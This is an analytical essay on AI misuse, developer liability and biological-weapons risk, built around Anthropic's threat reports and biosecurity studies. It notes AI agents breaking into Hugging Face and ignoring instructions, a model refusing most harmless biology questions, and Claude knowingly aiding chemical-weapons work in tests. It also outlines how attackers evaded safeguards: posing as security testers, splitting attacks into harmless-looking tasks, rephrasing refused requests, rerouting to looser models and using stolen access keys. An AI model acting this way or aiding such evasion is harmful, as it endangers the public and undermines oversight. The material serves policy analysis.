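Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 percent, or about 560, used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These figures leave out people Anthropic didn't catch and everyone who used another company's model. The law firm was summarising Anthropic's data, so its report is not an independent check.

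Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It can't show how common misuse is either, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical. It does show a wider range of people working the way GTG-1002 did, including suspected Russian spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, criminals who steal data and demand money for it, and a single French-speaking activist. The activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14. That is a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, though a political party's website is probably an easier target than a large technology company. The report also includes Chinese and Iranian state-linked groups, which makes it seem less odd that spies would choose a model whose maker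 might be watching.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of this report. Microsoft published an account of a method that the Russian group used to rob hotel guests over WiFi, and a group of journalists had already described a surveillance company that Anthropic caught in June 2026. Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for many of the cases, which its critics had wanted the year before. We still rely largely on the AI companies to tell us how often such cases occur.

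Anthropic also says people still choose the targets and decide what to do with the stolen data. It adds that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so a more autonomous attack is not necessarily a worse one.

### Guilty users out of reach

In the GTG-1002 case, the spies were clearly users separate from Anthropic, and they intended the harm. They chose whom to steal from and lied to get help. President Trump's order on AI hacking told prosecutors to pursue people like them. Blaming the user is right here, but it offers almost no remedy. If Anthropic has identified the spies correctly, they work for a government that is very unlikely to hand them over.

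Claude worked out which weaknesses to try and which stolen logins opened which systems, but the spies picked the victims and approved the serious steps. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face without anyone's approval, whereas Claude did what its users wanted. An attacker who delegates in this way is no less responsible than one who types every command.

No rule about who pays would have deterred the spies, so any easy precautions were up to the victims or Anthropic. The victims could do a good deal, since the methods were familiar, and most of the 30 targets seem to have kept the attackers out. But each target could see only its own systems, while Anthropic could see Claude's part in every attack. Anthropic also had reason to look, because this kind of misuse was foreseeable. In June 2025 it had found hackers using Claude in intrusions that people directed more closely than this campaign,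 and as Murray observes, people have known since ChatGPT's first days that role-play can get round a model's safeguards.

### A lockpick or a locksmith

The spies used role-play, telling Claude that it was working for a security testing firm, which companies hire to attack their systems and find the weak points before criminals do. They also divided the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless.

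The spies had to lie to Claude, which nobody has to do with a lockpick, so Claude seems comparable to an employee tricked by a criminal, such as a locksmith who opens a front door for a man who says he has lost his keys. Criminal law has long treated someone who gets an innocent person to carry out a crime for him as having committed it himself, so the man is a burglar and the locksmith is not. The *Restatement of Agency*, which treats a program as its user's instrument, would also attribute the act to the user. For the spies, then, it hardly matters whether Claude is compared to a tricked employee or a tool.

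The difference between a lockpick and a locksmith matters for Anthropic, because a lockpick's maker has no chance to ask what it is for, but a locksmith's employer does. People would expect the employer to train its staff to check that the customer lives at the address. If the same man rang from thirty addresses in a few weeks, they would also expect somebody in the office to notice, even if each locksmith had opened only one door.

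Claude differs from an employee in other ways. A locksmith can ask to see a driving licence or knock on a neighbour's door. Claude had little to go on except what the spies told it and the pieces of work they gave it, so it was less likely to see through their story. A locksmith who suspected something and went ahead anyway would also deserve some blame, but there is no point in blaming or punishing Claude. Anthropic has to supply the judgement that a suspicious employee would have used, either through the model's training or through the people and software that monitor its use.

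The word "tricked" is also a little convenient. A company whose lock opens with a bent hairpin has sold a weak lock, and it could not sensibly complain that somebody had deceived it. When Anthropic writes that the attackers manipulated Claude, the company comes across as one more victim, much as an AI company does when its agents "go rogue". The attackers did lie, and Claude would probably have refused an honest request, as Claude Code bluntly did when Murray asked it for a program he could use for hacking. But a lie that works on a model also reveals a fault in the model, and the developer is in the best position to fix it.

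The problem is hard to fix because the spies' claim to be security testers was plausible. Real testers ask for the same help, and a model that refused them all would leave their clients less safe. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it keeps releasing models that people can misuse, and adds that its own investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the campaign. The argument is sound, but it justifies giving these abilities only to testers who have proved who they are.

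### What Anthropic can do after the sale

Makers of dangerous tools can say that they lose control of them at the point of sale. A hardware shop can't control what happens to a crowbar after selling it, which is a good reason not to make the shop pay for burglaries. Most of the tools GTG-1002 used besides Claude were free security programs that anyone can download, and their developers likewise had no control over them after release.

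Anthropic does not hand over copies of Claude. Customers send requests to a service that Anthropic controls, so the company can watch use as it happens, refuse a request and close an account. The carmakers Ralph Nader criticised could do none of this. Some service businesses can, though. Banks have to watch payments for signs of money laundering, and a telephone company can cut off a line. But it is new for the maker of such a powerful tool to have this control, and to see the work itself as well as the payment for it.

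Refusals mainly stop crude requests. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests from one Iranian operation, but that its safeguards were less effective when the user split the work into smaller pieces. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for the Chinese security services on suppressing unrest. The user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to "control".

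Monitoring is better suited to catching patient attackers, because a company can look at many sessions together even when each one seems innocent. But it can be slow. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 only after some of the break-ins had probably succeeded. It has not said when they happened, so it is unclear whether any took place during the ten days it spent tracing accounts. Closing the first account at once might have warned the spies before Anthropic found the rest. Each company also sees only its own customers, so tips from other companies can help. Anthropic found a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI.

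Closing accounts is the easiest of the three to get round. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month on stolen access keys, the codes that businesses use to connect their software to Claude. Activity on a stolen key appears under an innocent customer's name, so a ban affects that customer first. Some of these customers had carelessly left their keys in public code or apps, but they had no part in the break-ins.

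These weaknesses are a reason to limit the developer's duty. A determined spy will sometimes get through, and it would be harsh to call the developer negligent every time. It is fair to ask whether the company looked for misuse across accounts as well as in single messages, how quickly it acted, and whether it fixed what the last attacker had exploited. Under Learned Hand's test, a company that already handles every request will find it hard to argue that checking them costs more than the break-ins would.

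The best evidence that safeguards change what people do comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic accuses of trying to copy the hacking skills of American models. Zhipu first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up because of its safeguards. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. If that is typical, attackers will mostly avoid a careful developer by using its competitors' models, unless those competitors are careful too. That is a reason to impose the duty by law on all developers.

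Monitoring intrudes on privacy. Anthropic says that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, secretly passed many of its own customers' requests to Claude. As a result, Anthropic saw working passwords belonging to large Chinese companies, and surveillance records that a user was analysing to decide whether one man in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Those customers had not chosen to send Anthropic anything. Investigators who read enough conversations to catch spies will also read many unrelated ones. Software should therefore do most of the checking, and staff should open a conversation only when they have a specific reason.

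### Models that anyone can download

All these powers depend on the model staying on computers that the developer controls. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model. The developer doesn't see these users' requests and has no accounts to close. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. The claim that the maker loses control at the point of sale is therefore true of these models, even more than of cars, because a carmaker can recall a faulty car but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

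According to Anthropic, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system can write a dossier on any phone number without the court order that Malian law requires for some of the records. Anthropic banned him, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the system kept running because it uses AI models on the service's own machines.

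Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also put a model's abilities beyond its developer's control. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission, and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain, but it is right that its safeguards do not carry over to the copies. Because several of these companies publish their models' weights, abilities distilled from Claude can end up in models that nobody monitors.

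A developer that publishes a model's weights still decides whether to publish them. Before doing so, it has to learn through testing what Anthropic can learn by monitoring use, including what the model will do once someone has removed its refusals. After publication, cloud companies that host the model can monitor their customers, much as Anthropic does, but no one monitors people who run it on private machines.

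Publishing weights also has benefits. Researchers can examine the model, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to a company in another country. Moonshot's customers might have wanted that option. For most models these benefits probably outweigh the extra help to hackers, who already have plenty of free tools, but that gets harder to argue as models improve. If Klein's estimate is right, Claude saved GTG-1002 about nine salaries in 2025. Once somebody publishes a model that can do the same work, no one can ban the next group that uses it.

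## Biological weapons, a risk that may depend on malicious people

Most people who kill someone with a car did not mean to hurt anyone. Making a biological weapon is deliberate, so a user who starts an epidemic with an AI system's help will almost certainly be culpable. The spies who used Claude were also guilty, but they wanted data. One successful attack with a contagious disease could kill more people than years of accidents involving AI.

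### A danger that hardly ever shows up

Malicious people dominate a risk if they account for most of its expected harm, even if they cause almost none of the incidents. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

Take an invented AI system with 100 million users, ten of whom want to kill as many people as they can. Each has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, and a success kills a million people. The expected number of deaths a year is

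10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Suppose the system's ordinary mistakes, such as bad medical advice, kill another 500 people a year. The ten attackers then account for about 95 percent of expected deaths, although one of them succeeds only once a century on average. In a typical year, all 500 recorded deaths would be accidental.

Now suppose a more capable version raises each attacker's chance to 1 percent. Expected deaths from attacks rise to 100,000 a year, but the accident figures stay the same. There is still a 90 percent chance that all ten attackers fail in the first year. The chance of a decade without a successful attack falls from 90 percent to about 37 percent, so such a decade would still be unsurprising. Ten quiet years would give a regulator only weak evidence that the danger had not grown tenfold, whereas cars crash often enough for crash statistics to be useful.

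Failed attempts would give a better warning. In this example, about ten people a year try, and if someone detected their attempts, a regulator could learn a good deal without waiting for one to succeed.

Malicious people cause all 100,000 of those deaths, but 90,000 of them would not happen without the more capable system. The attackers deserve the blame, yet the system's design still matters, just as medicine packaging mattered after strangers poisoned capsules on shop shelves. Punishment is also a poor remedy, because someone prepared to kill a million people may not fear prison, and the police usually arrive after the attack.

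The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack kills a million people. If it killed a hundred, the first version of the example would give one expected death a year, and accidents would dominate. The death tolls of the few real attacks are much closer to a hundred than to a million.

### Why there have been so few attacks

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* calls successful biological attacks exceedingly rare. Even the effect of a notorious early plan is hard to assess. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst planned to infect Native Americans with smallpox, but the disease was already spreading, and nobody knows how many deaths he caused. David Manheim, who founded a group that studies such risks, told the magazine that "most people don't want to do terrorism". People who do want to commit it seldom also have the expertise and resources.

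Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had motive, money, laboratories and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread disease or toxins in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died in those attempts. Its members lacked practical skill, and its materials were poor and included a harmless type of anthrax bacteria used for vaccines. The cult eventually turned to nerve gas, a chemical weapon, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

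The person who posted anthrax to American news organisations and senators in 2001 did have the skill. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider who would not have needed an AI's help.

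These cases support the view that few people have both motive and skill. But Aum Shinrikyo failed largely because it lacked skill, and people worry that the expertise AI companies sell could make up for that lack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that many malicious people would kill millions if it were easy, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". Nobody knows how many such people there are, so the figure of ten attackers is the least certain number in the example.

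### What chatbots add for a beginner

It is easier to measure how much AI helps people than to measure their motives. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners with this kind of laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The participants worked with a harmless virus. Half, chosen at random, could use chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The chatbots ran without the filters that companies normally use to block dangerous requests.

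Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so the result does not show that chatbots are useless. The researchers had expected about 19 percent to finish without AI and 40 percent with it. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

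The chatbot users did better on some measures. About 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they generally got further through each task. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

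In the invented example, an uplift of 1.4 would raise expected deaths from 10,000 to 14,000, and the top of the range would raise them to about 26,000. The example's tenfold increase is well outside the range. But small gains can multiply over a long project. If an attack took five steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be more than five times as likely to succeed. The volunteers showed no sign of such a gain on the main sequence, but they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

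Bad advice seems to be one reason for the small effect. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the chatbots often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Homeland Security Newswire summarises a later analysis of the transcripts by the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which also found that wrong advice was frequent. A beginner would struggle to notice it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

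Written tests make AI look much more dangerous. SecureBio gave leading virologists parts of an exam on troubleshooting experiments, and they scored 22 percent on average. Beginners with AI scored 28 percent in a separate study, and the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own. The beginners may have scored lower than the models partly because they asked the wrong questions or didn't trust the right answers. If so, uplift could grow as people get better at using chatbots, even if the models don't improve.

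However, models have improved since the trial ended in August 2025, and its researchers warn against using it to estimate the worst that newer models could do. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to be public.

### What developers say about their newer models

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. This was a precaution. A company can fail to rule out a risk because its tests are not good enough.

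Their later statements are more definite. According to *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* in The Indian Express, Anthropic says that older models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that its newer ones can. The trial of beginners did not study skilled users.

OpenAI rates its models against thresholds and requires stronger safeguards as they cross them. On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of hazardous knowledge, it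 refused 9.4 percent of questions and answered 78.3 percent correctly, while Astra refused 29.2 percent and answered 63.3 percent correctly. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the knowledge a model withholds by refusing. That score was 85 percent, just above the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

Rosalind and Astra have the same weights, so Rosalind probably gives more correct answers because it refuses less often. Much of the public's protection therefore comes from Astra's refusals, which is a reason to take attempts to get around them seriously.

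OpenAI says its tests measure specific abilities, not the full ability to cause biological harm. Some of its newer tests are further from an actual attack. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and another that rewards original methods in computational biology. OpenAI reasonably argues that scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate, but nobody can turn a score for creativity, or a rating of High, into the probability that a malicious person succeeds.

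Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots such as Claude have had a relatively limited net effect on the risk of biological weapons so far. In Enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on a New York Times analysis, he adds that models built specifically for biological research could change this. In August 2026, scientists announced that they had used such models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Such advances mainly help people who already have a laboratory.

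### Scientists whose purpose nobody can prove

Anthropic's September 2026 report described five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

In May 2026 Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at escaping the immune system. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that the application called the researchers civilians although the work was linked to a military research institute. In another case,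 a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked that user from its more capable models but not from its weaker ones.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read Anthropic's report before it came out, sees "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" in these cases, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. His reading goes further than Anthropic's, and outsiders cannot judge which is more accurate because Anthropic is withholding the names of the institutions and countries.

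Either way, the cases complicate the claim that the same people seldom have both the motive and the skill. A government can supply the motive, laboratories and money, and hire people with the skill. Uplift for such a team would mean faster work, and we can learn little about that from a trial of beginners.

Accidents also complicate the idea that malicious people dominate the risk. If the chikungunya researchers were honest, the main danger in their work would be an accident, such as a virus escaping from the laboratory. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of an article in the medical journal BMJ, laboratory leaks are not uncommon. In the invented example, suppose AI also sped up legitimate but risky research enough to add a 1 percent chance each year of a leak that killed a million people. That would add 10,000 expected accidental deaths a year, as many as the attackers cause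 in the first version.

A third possibility is that an AI agent causes the harm without anyone asking for it. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. But people who worry about malicious users rightly insist that a lack of attacks proves little about rare disasters, and the same applies to misaligned agents. The estimate that malicious people account for most biological risk therefore rests on a judgement that misaligned agents are less likely than malicious people to attempt an attack. That judgement seems right for 2026, but the invented example shows how small a probability would be enough to change it.

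### Defences at the model or further along

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the main defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the model, where an attacker has to act in the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or a scam, so a model either refuses too much or lets determined attackers through. They consider email filters and secure browsers better protection. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the stages where someone obtains materials and suppliers screen orders.

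The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, mainly argues that controlling models protects people for only a short time. Openly published models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a rule that keeps dangerous abilities out of one company's product keeps them out of reach for a few months at most. To do better, governments would have to license models and restrict publication, and do so again for each new technology. Nuclear controls worked somewhat better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the methods for building AI are well known. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would help no matter which model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all.

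They also object that restrictions on AI companies burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm. This sounds like the user-misconduct framing, though it comes from academics, not a company defending itself. But their remedy is very different, because they want society to make attacks harder for everyone instead of relying on correcting or punishing the attackers.

People who prefer controls on the model point out that the developer can act before the attacker has anything to buy or release. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, some also argue that certain outputs are harmful in themselves, so preventing them at the source is most efficient. The paper finds much of the criticism of controls on models compelling but does not try to settle the dispute.

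The scam email is a weaker analogy for biology than for hacking. Almost any security tester may need a program that breaks into a computer, but there is a small set of biological questions that very few innocent people ask. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes BioTIER, a test that applies this idea to 542 prompts in three groups. SecureBio thinks models should restrict the most dangerous topics, answer verified researchers' questions about a middle group, and discuss ordinary biology with anyone. OpenAI's approved customers for GPT-Rosalind-6 roughly correspond to these verified researchers.

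The test results also show that these controls are imprecise. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37 to 57 percent. Before the change, the model refused most of the ordinary biology questions on the test, which hurt honest users. Monitoring is also imprecise. In the invented example, software that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would flag about 100,000 innocent people while looking for ten guilty ones.

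People can also evade these controls. One expert compared them to a "flimsy wooden fence", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The people behind the chikungunya application reached Claude through a platform that sent any prompt Claude refused to models with looser safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator returned under new identities.

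Downstream defences also have gaps. Screening orders would probably not have stopped someone like the FBI's suspect in 2001, who worked with anthrax every day, and may not stop a government that runs its own laboratories. It also depends on many suppliers in many countries. The United States introduced new rules for ordering synthetic DNA in 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the coverage in the journal Science. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the American government is bad at work that needs many agencies to cooperate, and they suspect this is partly why controls on a few companies appeal to politicians.

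The two kinds of defence miss different attackers, so it is worth having both. RAND recommends several layers, including limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. If refusals stopped half of the attacks in the more dangerous version of the example and screening independently stopped half of the rest, expected deaths would fall from 100,000 to 25,000. If an attacker then switched to a model that refuses nothing, screening would still apply. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about which layer will last longer, but the narrow refusals cause honest users little trouble and are available now.

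### Who gains from warnings about outsiders

AI companies benefit when people worry about bad users, because the worry draws attention away from what the companies' own systems do. Critics of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 had already suspected that it was a sales pitch and a bid for favourable rules. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that Anthropic released its September report while it was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers resigned over the industry's conduct. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* presented the humans, not the AI agents, as the threat. That was accurate about the five cases, but it also suited an industry whose agents had broken into other companies' computers that summer.

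None of this shows that the warnings are false or that Anthropic timed its report to suit itself.

Companies also have a reason to play down the danger when asked what their own product did. In April 2026 several biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that the chatbots had given them detailed and alarming answers. David Relman of Stanford said that one was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. So the companies tend to describe AI as dangerous when they discuss malicious users in general, but as offering little more than public information when someone produces a transcript. The two positions can be consistent, because the general warnings are mostly about newer and future models, but it helps to notice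 which one a company is using.

Wholly independent evidence is hard to find. The funders of the trial of beginners included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The February 2026 study, in which beginners worked with AI on biology problems at a computer, has a co-author who now works at OpenAI. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies should probably pay for research into risks they create, but a government laboratory that gets most of its money from two developers may find it awkward to criticise them.

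The trial found a much smaller effect than the industry's warnings would suggest, which does count in favour of its independence. The evidence from outside the companies shows that models know a great deal about dangerous biology, that beginners in 2025 gained little practical help from them, and that experts find some of the answers alarming. It doesn't show how many people want to use the models for mass murder, and the companies have published no evidence on that either.

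### How obedience can help the wrong person

Developers try to prevent misalignment by training AI systems to do what people want. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that this can make misuse worse. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would be better than people at virtually all intellectual work, but they say a milder version of the problem may exist already.

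The argument starts from the observation that an AI system nobody can direct is of little use to a terrorist. It might do something terrible by itself, but it would not reliably carry out a plan with many steps. Training makes a system more predictable and more useful, for malicious people as well as honest ones. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model better at explaining dangerous things accurately. Harmlessness training is supposed to prevent this, but attackers exploit conflicts between the three aims or, if they have the model's weights, retrain it to stop refusing.

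They think the problem could be avoided. An aligned system is one that tries to do what some group of people wants, and if that group included everyone affected, the system would not help one member kill the rest. But they doubt companies will build systems this way, because customers seldom want an assistant that resists instructions. Safety researchers also often want AI systems to accept correction from people, and a system that lets anyone who controls it change its goals will accept malicious changes too.

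Some early evidence suggests that a model can be too willing to go along with its user. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while operating a computer through its screen in Anthropic's tests, sometimes knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways". That does not prove that training for helpfulness was the cause. In July, OpenAI's agents had the opposite fault of ignoring explicit instructions.

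Whether it is worth making an AI system more obedient depends partly on how well other defences can stop attacks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a poorly aligned system has a 2 percent chance each year of causing, by itself, a disaster that kills a million people. Its unreliability keeps each of the ten attackers' chance of success at 0.1 percent. Better training cuts the chance of the system causing such a disaster to 0.2 percent but raises each attacker's chance to 0.5 percent. Good screening of materials would stop four in five attacks but none of the disasters the system causes by itself.

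| Expected deaths a year | Before better training | After better training |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 20,000 + 10,000 = 30,000 | 2,000 + 50,000 = 52,000 |
| Screening stops four in five attacks | 20,000 + 2,000 = 22,000 | 2,000 + 10,000 = 12,000 |

The better-behaved system is more dangerous overall without screening, but with screening the same training cuts expected deaths by almost half. Other figures would give different results, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their argument is speculative and covers only a few training methods. But the table shows why leaving AI systems poorly aligned would be the wrong response. Someone who fears misuse has a strong reason to want both better training and better screening.

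They recommend measures that should reduce both risks, such as independent risk assessments before release, checks on customers' identities, clear liability for harm, and less of a race between companies and countries. They also want companies to publish enough about their training to show outsiders how it balances users' interests against everyone else's. Companies have a financial reason to favour users, who pay more for a system that does what they ask. The people an attacker would harm mostly don't pay for that system, and they have no say in how obedient it is.

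## What the histories of other products can and cannot predict

Some people predict that AI companies will behave like carmakers or cigarette makers, and there is now enough evidence to check some of their predictions. Four are the most common.

| Prediction | Main older case | Result for AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will blame other people | Cars before the 1960s | Mostly right |
| Companies will deny the danger | Cigarettes | Wrong about AI in general, closer to right about particular harms |
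| Public injury records will move blame to the maker | Cars | Hard to test, because there are few such records |
| Changing the product works better than correcting users | Cars, then medicine packaging | Right for most harms, with exceptions |

### Blaming other people

OpenAI listed Adam Raine's "misuse" among the possible causes of his death, X's defenders compared Grok to a pen, and Meta pointed to the firm it had hired to test its model. X and Meta have also written contracts that make customers responsible for what AI features do.

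These are statements from companies under attack. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied what AI companies write in calmer moments, using 75 documents about safety that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published on their own websites by July 2025. The companies described safety as a duty they shared with users, governments and civil society, but said little about who would answer for a harm after it happened.

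De and colleagues describe a real gap, since the documents contain a lot about who should act and not much about who should pay. But they set out to show how companies use language to keep power, and a less suspicious reader might see nothing odd in shared responsibility. Road safety also depends on drivers, police and the people who build roads, and one Google document puts companies and developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors".

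The main exception is the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI had no user to blame and admitted that its own safeguards had failed. Companies seem to blame others when there is someone else to blame, which is usually the case.

### Denying the danger

In December 1953 executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the growing evidence against smoking. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), they decided to keep asking for more research rather than attack the findings directly. In court, cigarette companies also argued that smokers had known the risks and chosen to take them. This was hard to reconcile with their claim that the risks were unproven. Leaked documents later showed how much the companies had known, and in 1998 the largest of them agreed to pay 46 states at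 least $206 billion over 25 years.

AI companies have done nearly the opposite. Their executives say in public that the technology could kill enormous numbers of people. Anthropic told three organisations that its models had broken into their systems, and two of them had not noticed. A cigarette company in 1960 would probably not have told smokers about harm they had not yet discovered.

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making, thinks the warnings serve the companies better than denial would. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and false information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Talk of the end of civilisation made those problems look small and implied that only the systems' builders could control them. He points out that some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium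 on new models that March and that none kept to it. By September European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the warning, and a few months later she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

The opposing explanation is that the executives believe their own warnings. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Some people without an AI company to protect give the same warning, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. The warnings also create a legal risk, because a company that has told the public its models might help someone build a weapon will struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen this. And the final AI Act gave the developers of the most powerful models extra duties, which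 an industry trying to escape regulation would hardly have asked for.

Both explanations can be true of the same person. Kayser-Bril shows that attention moved and that companies benefited, but he infers the purpose from the benefit. He accepts that a secret agreement among the executives is unlikely. Their being sincere would not refute his point about the effect, because a sincere warning can still draw attention away from deepfake victims.

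The tobacco prediction is more accurate for particular harms. Kayser-Bril mentions a March 2026 trial in which experts for Meta and YouTube said the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. When biosecurity experts produced alarming answers from chatbots, the companies replied that the information was already public. In a document that De and colleagues quote, Google wants governments to change liability law "only after thorough research" has shown that existing law fails, which sounds a lot like the strategy tobacco companies adopted at the Plaza Hotel. AI companies admit that their technology may be dangerous to everyone but dispute individual victims' cases, so someone with a specific injury faces much the same defence as a smoker did.

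### Counting the injured

Since 1975 the US government has kept a record of every fatal crash on a public road. The information comes from police, coroners and state agencies, not from carmakers. Because the government also estimates how far Americans drive, anyone can work out whether driving is getting safer. Safety campaigners could use figures like these against carmakers, even though the older accident reports had encouraged people to blame drivers.

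The history of guns shows that injury data shifts blame to a product's maker only if people can study the data and a court or regulator can act on what they find. American death certificates record tens of thousands of gun deaths a year, but the law has moved away from blaming gun makers. In 1996 Congress barred the federal health agency that studies injuries from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control, and federal funding for research on gun injuries nearly disappeared for more than twenty years. In 2005 Congress blocked most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Some claims still get through, and in 2022 the insurers of the gun maker Remington agreed to pay $73 million to the families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School, who had sued over the way the company advertised its rifle.

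For AI, most of the data does not exist yet. OpenAI wrote the fullest technical account of the Hugging Face attack and limited the questions that outside investigators could ask. Anthropic chooses which misuse cases to publish. Public catalogues of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they mostly contain what journalists noticed. No one outside the companies knows how many conversations or agent runs take place, the equivalent of miles driven for cars. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning is the nearest thing to a proper rate, and it produced that estimate voluntarily, by its own method.

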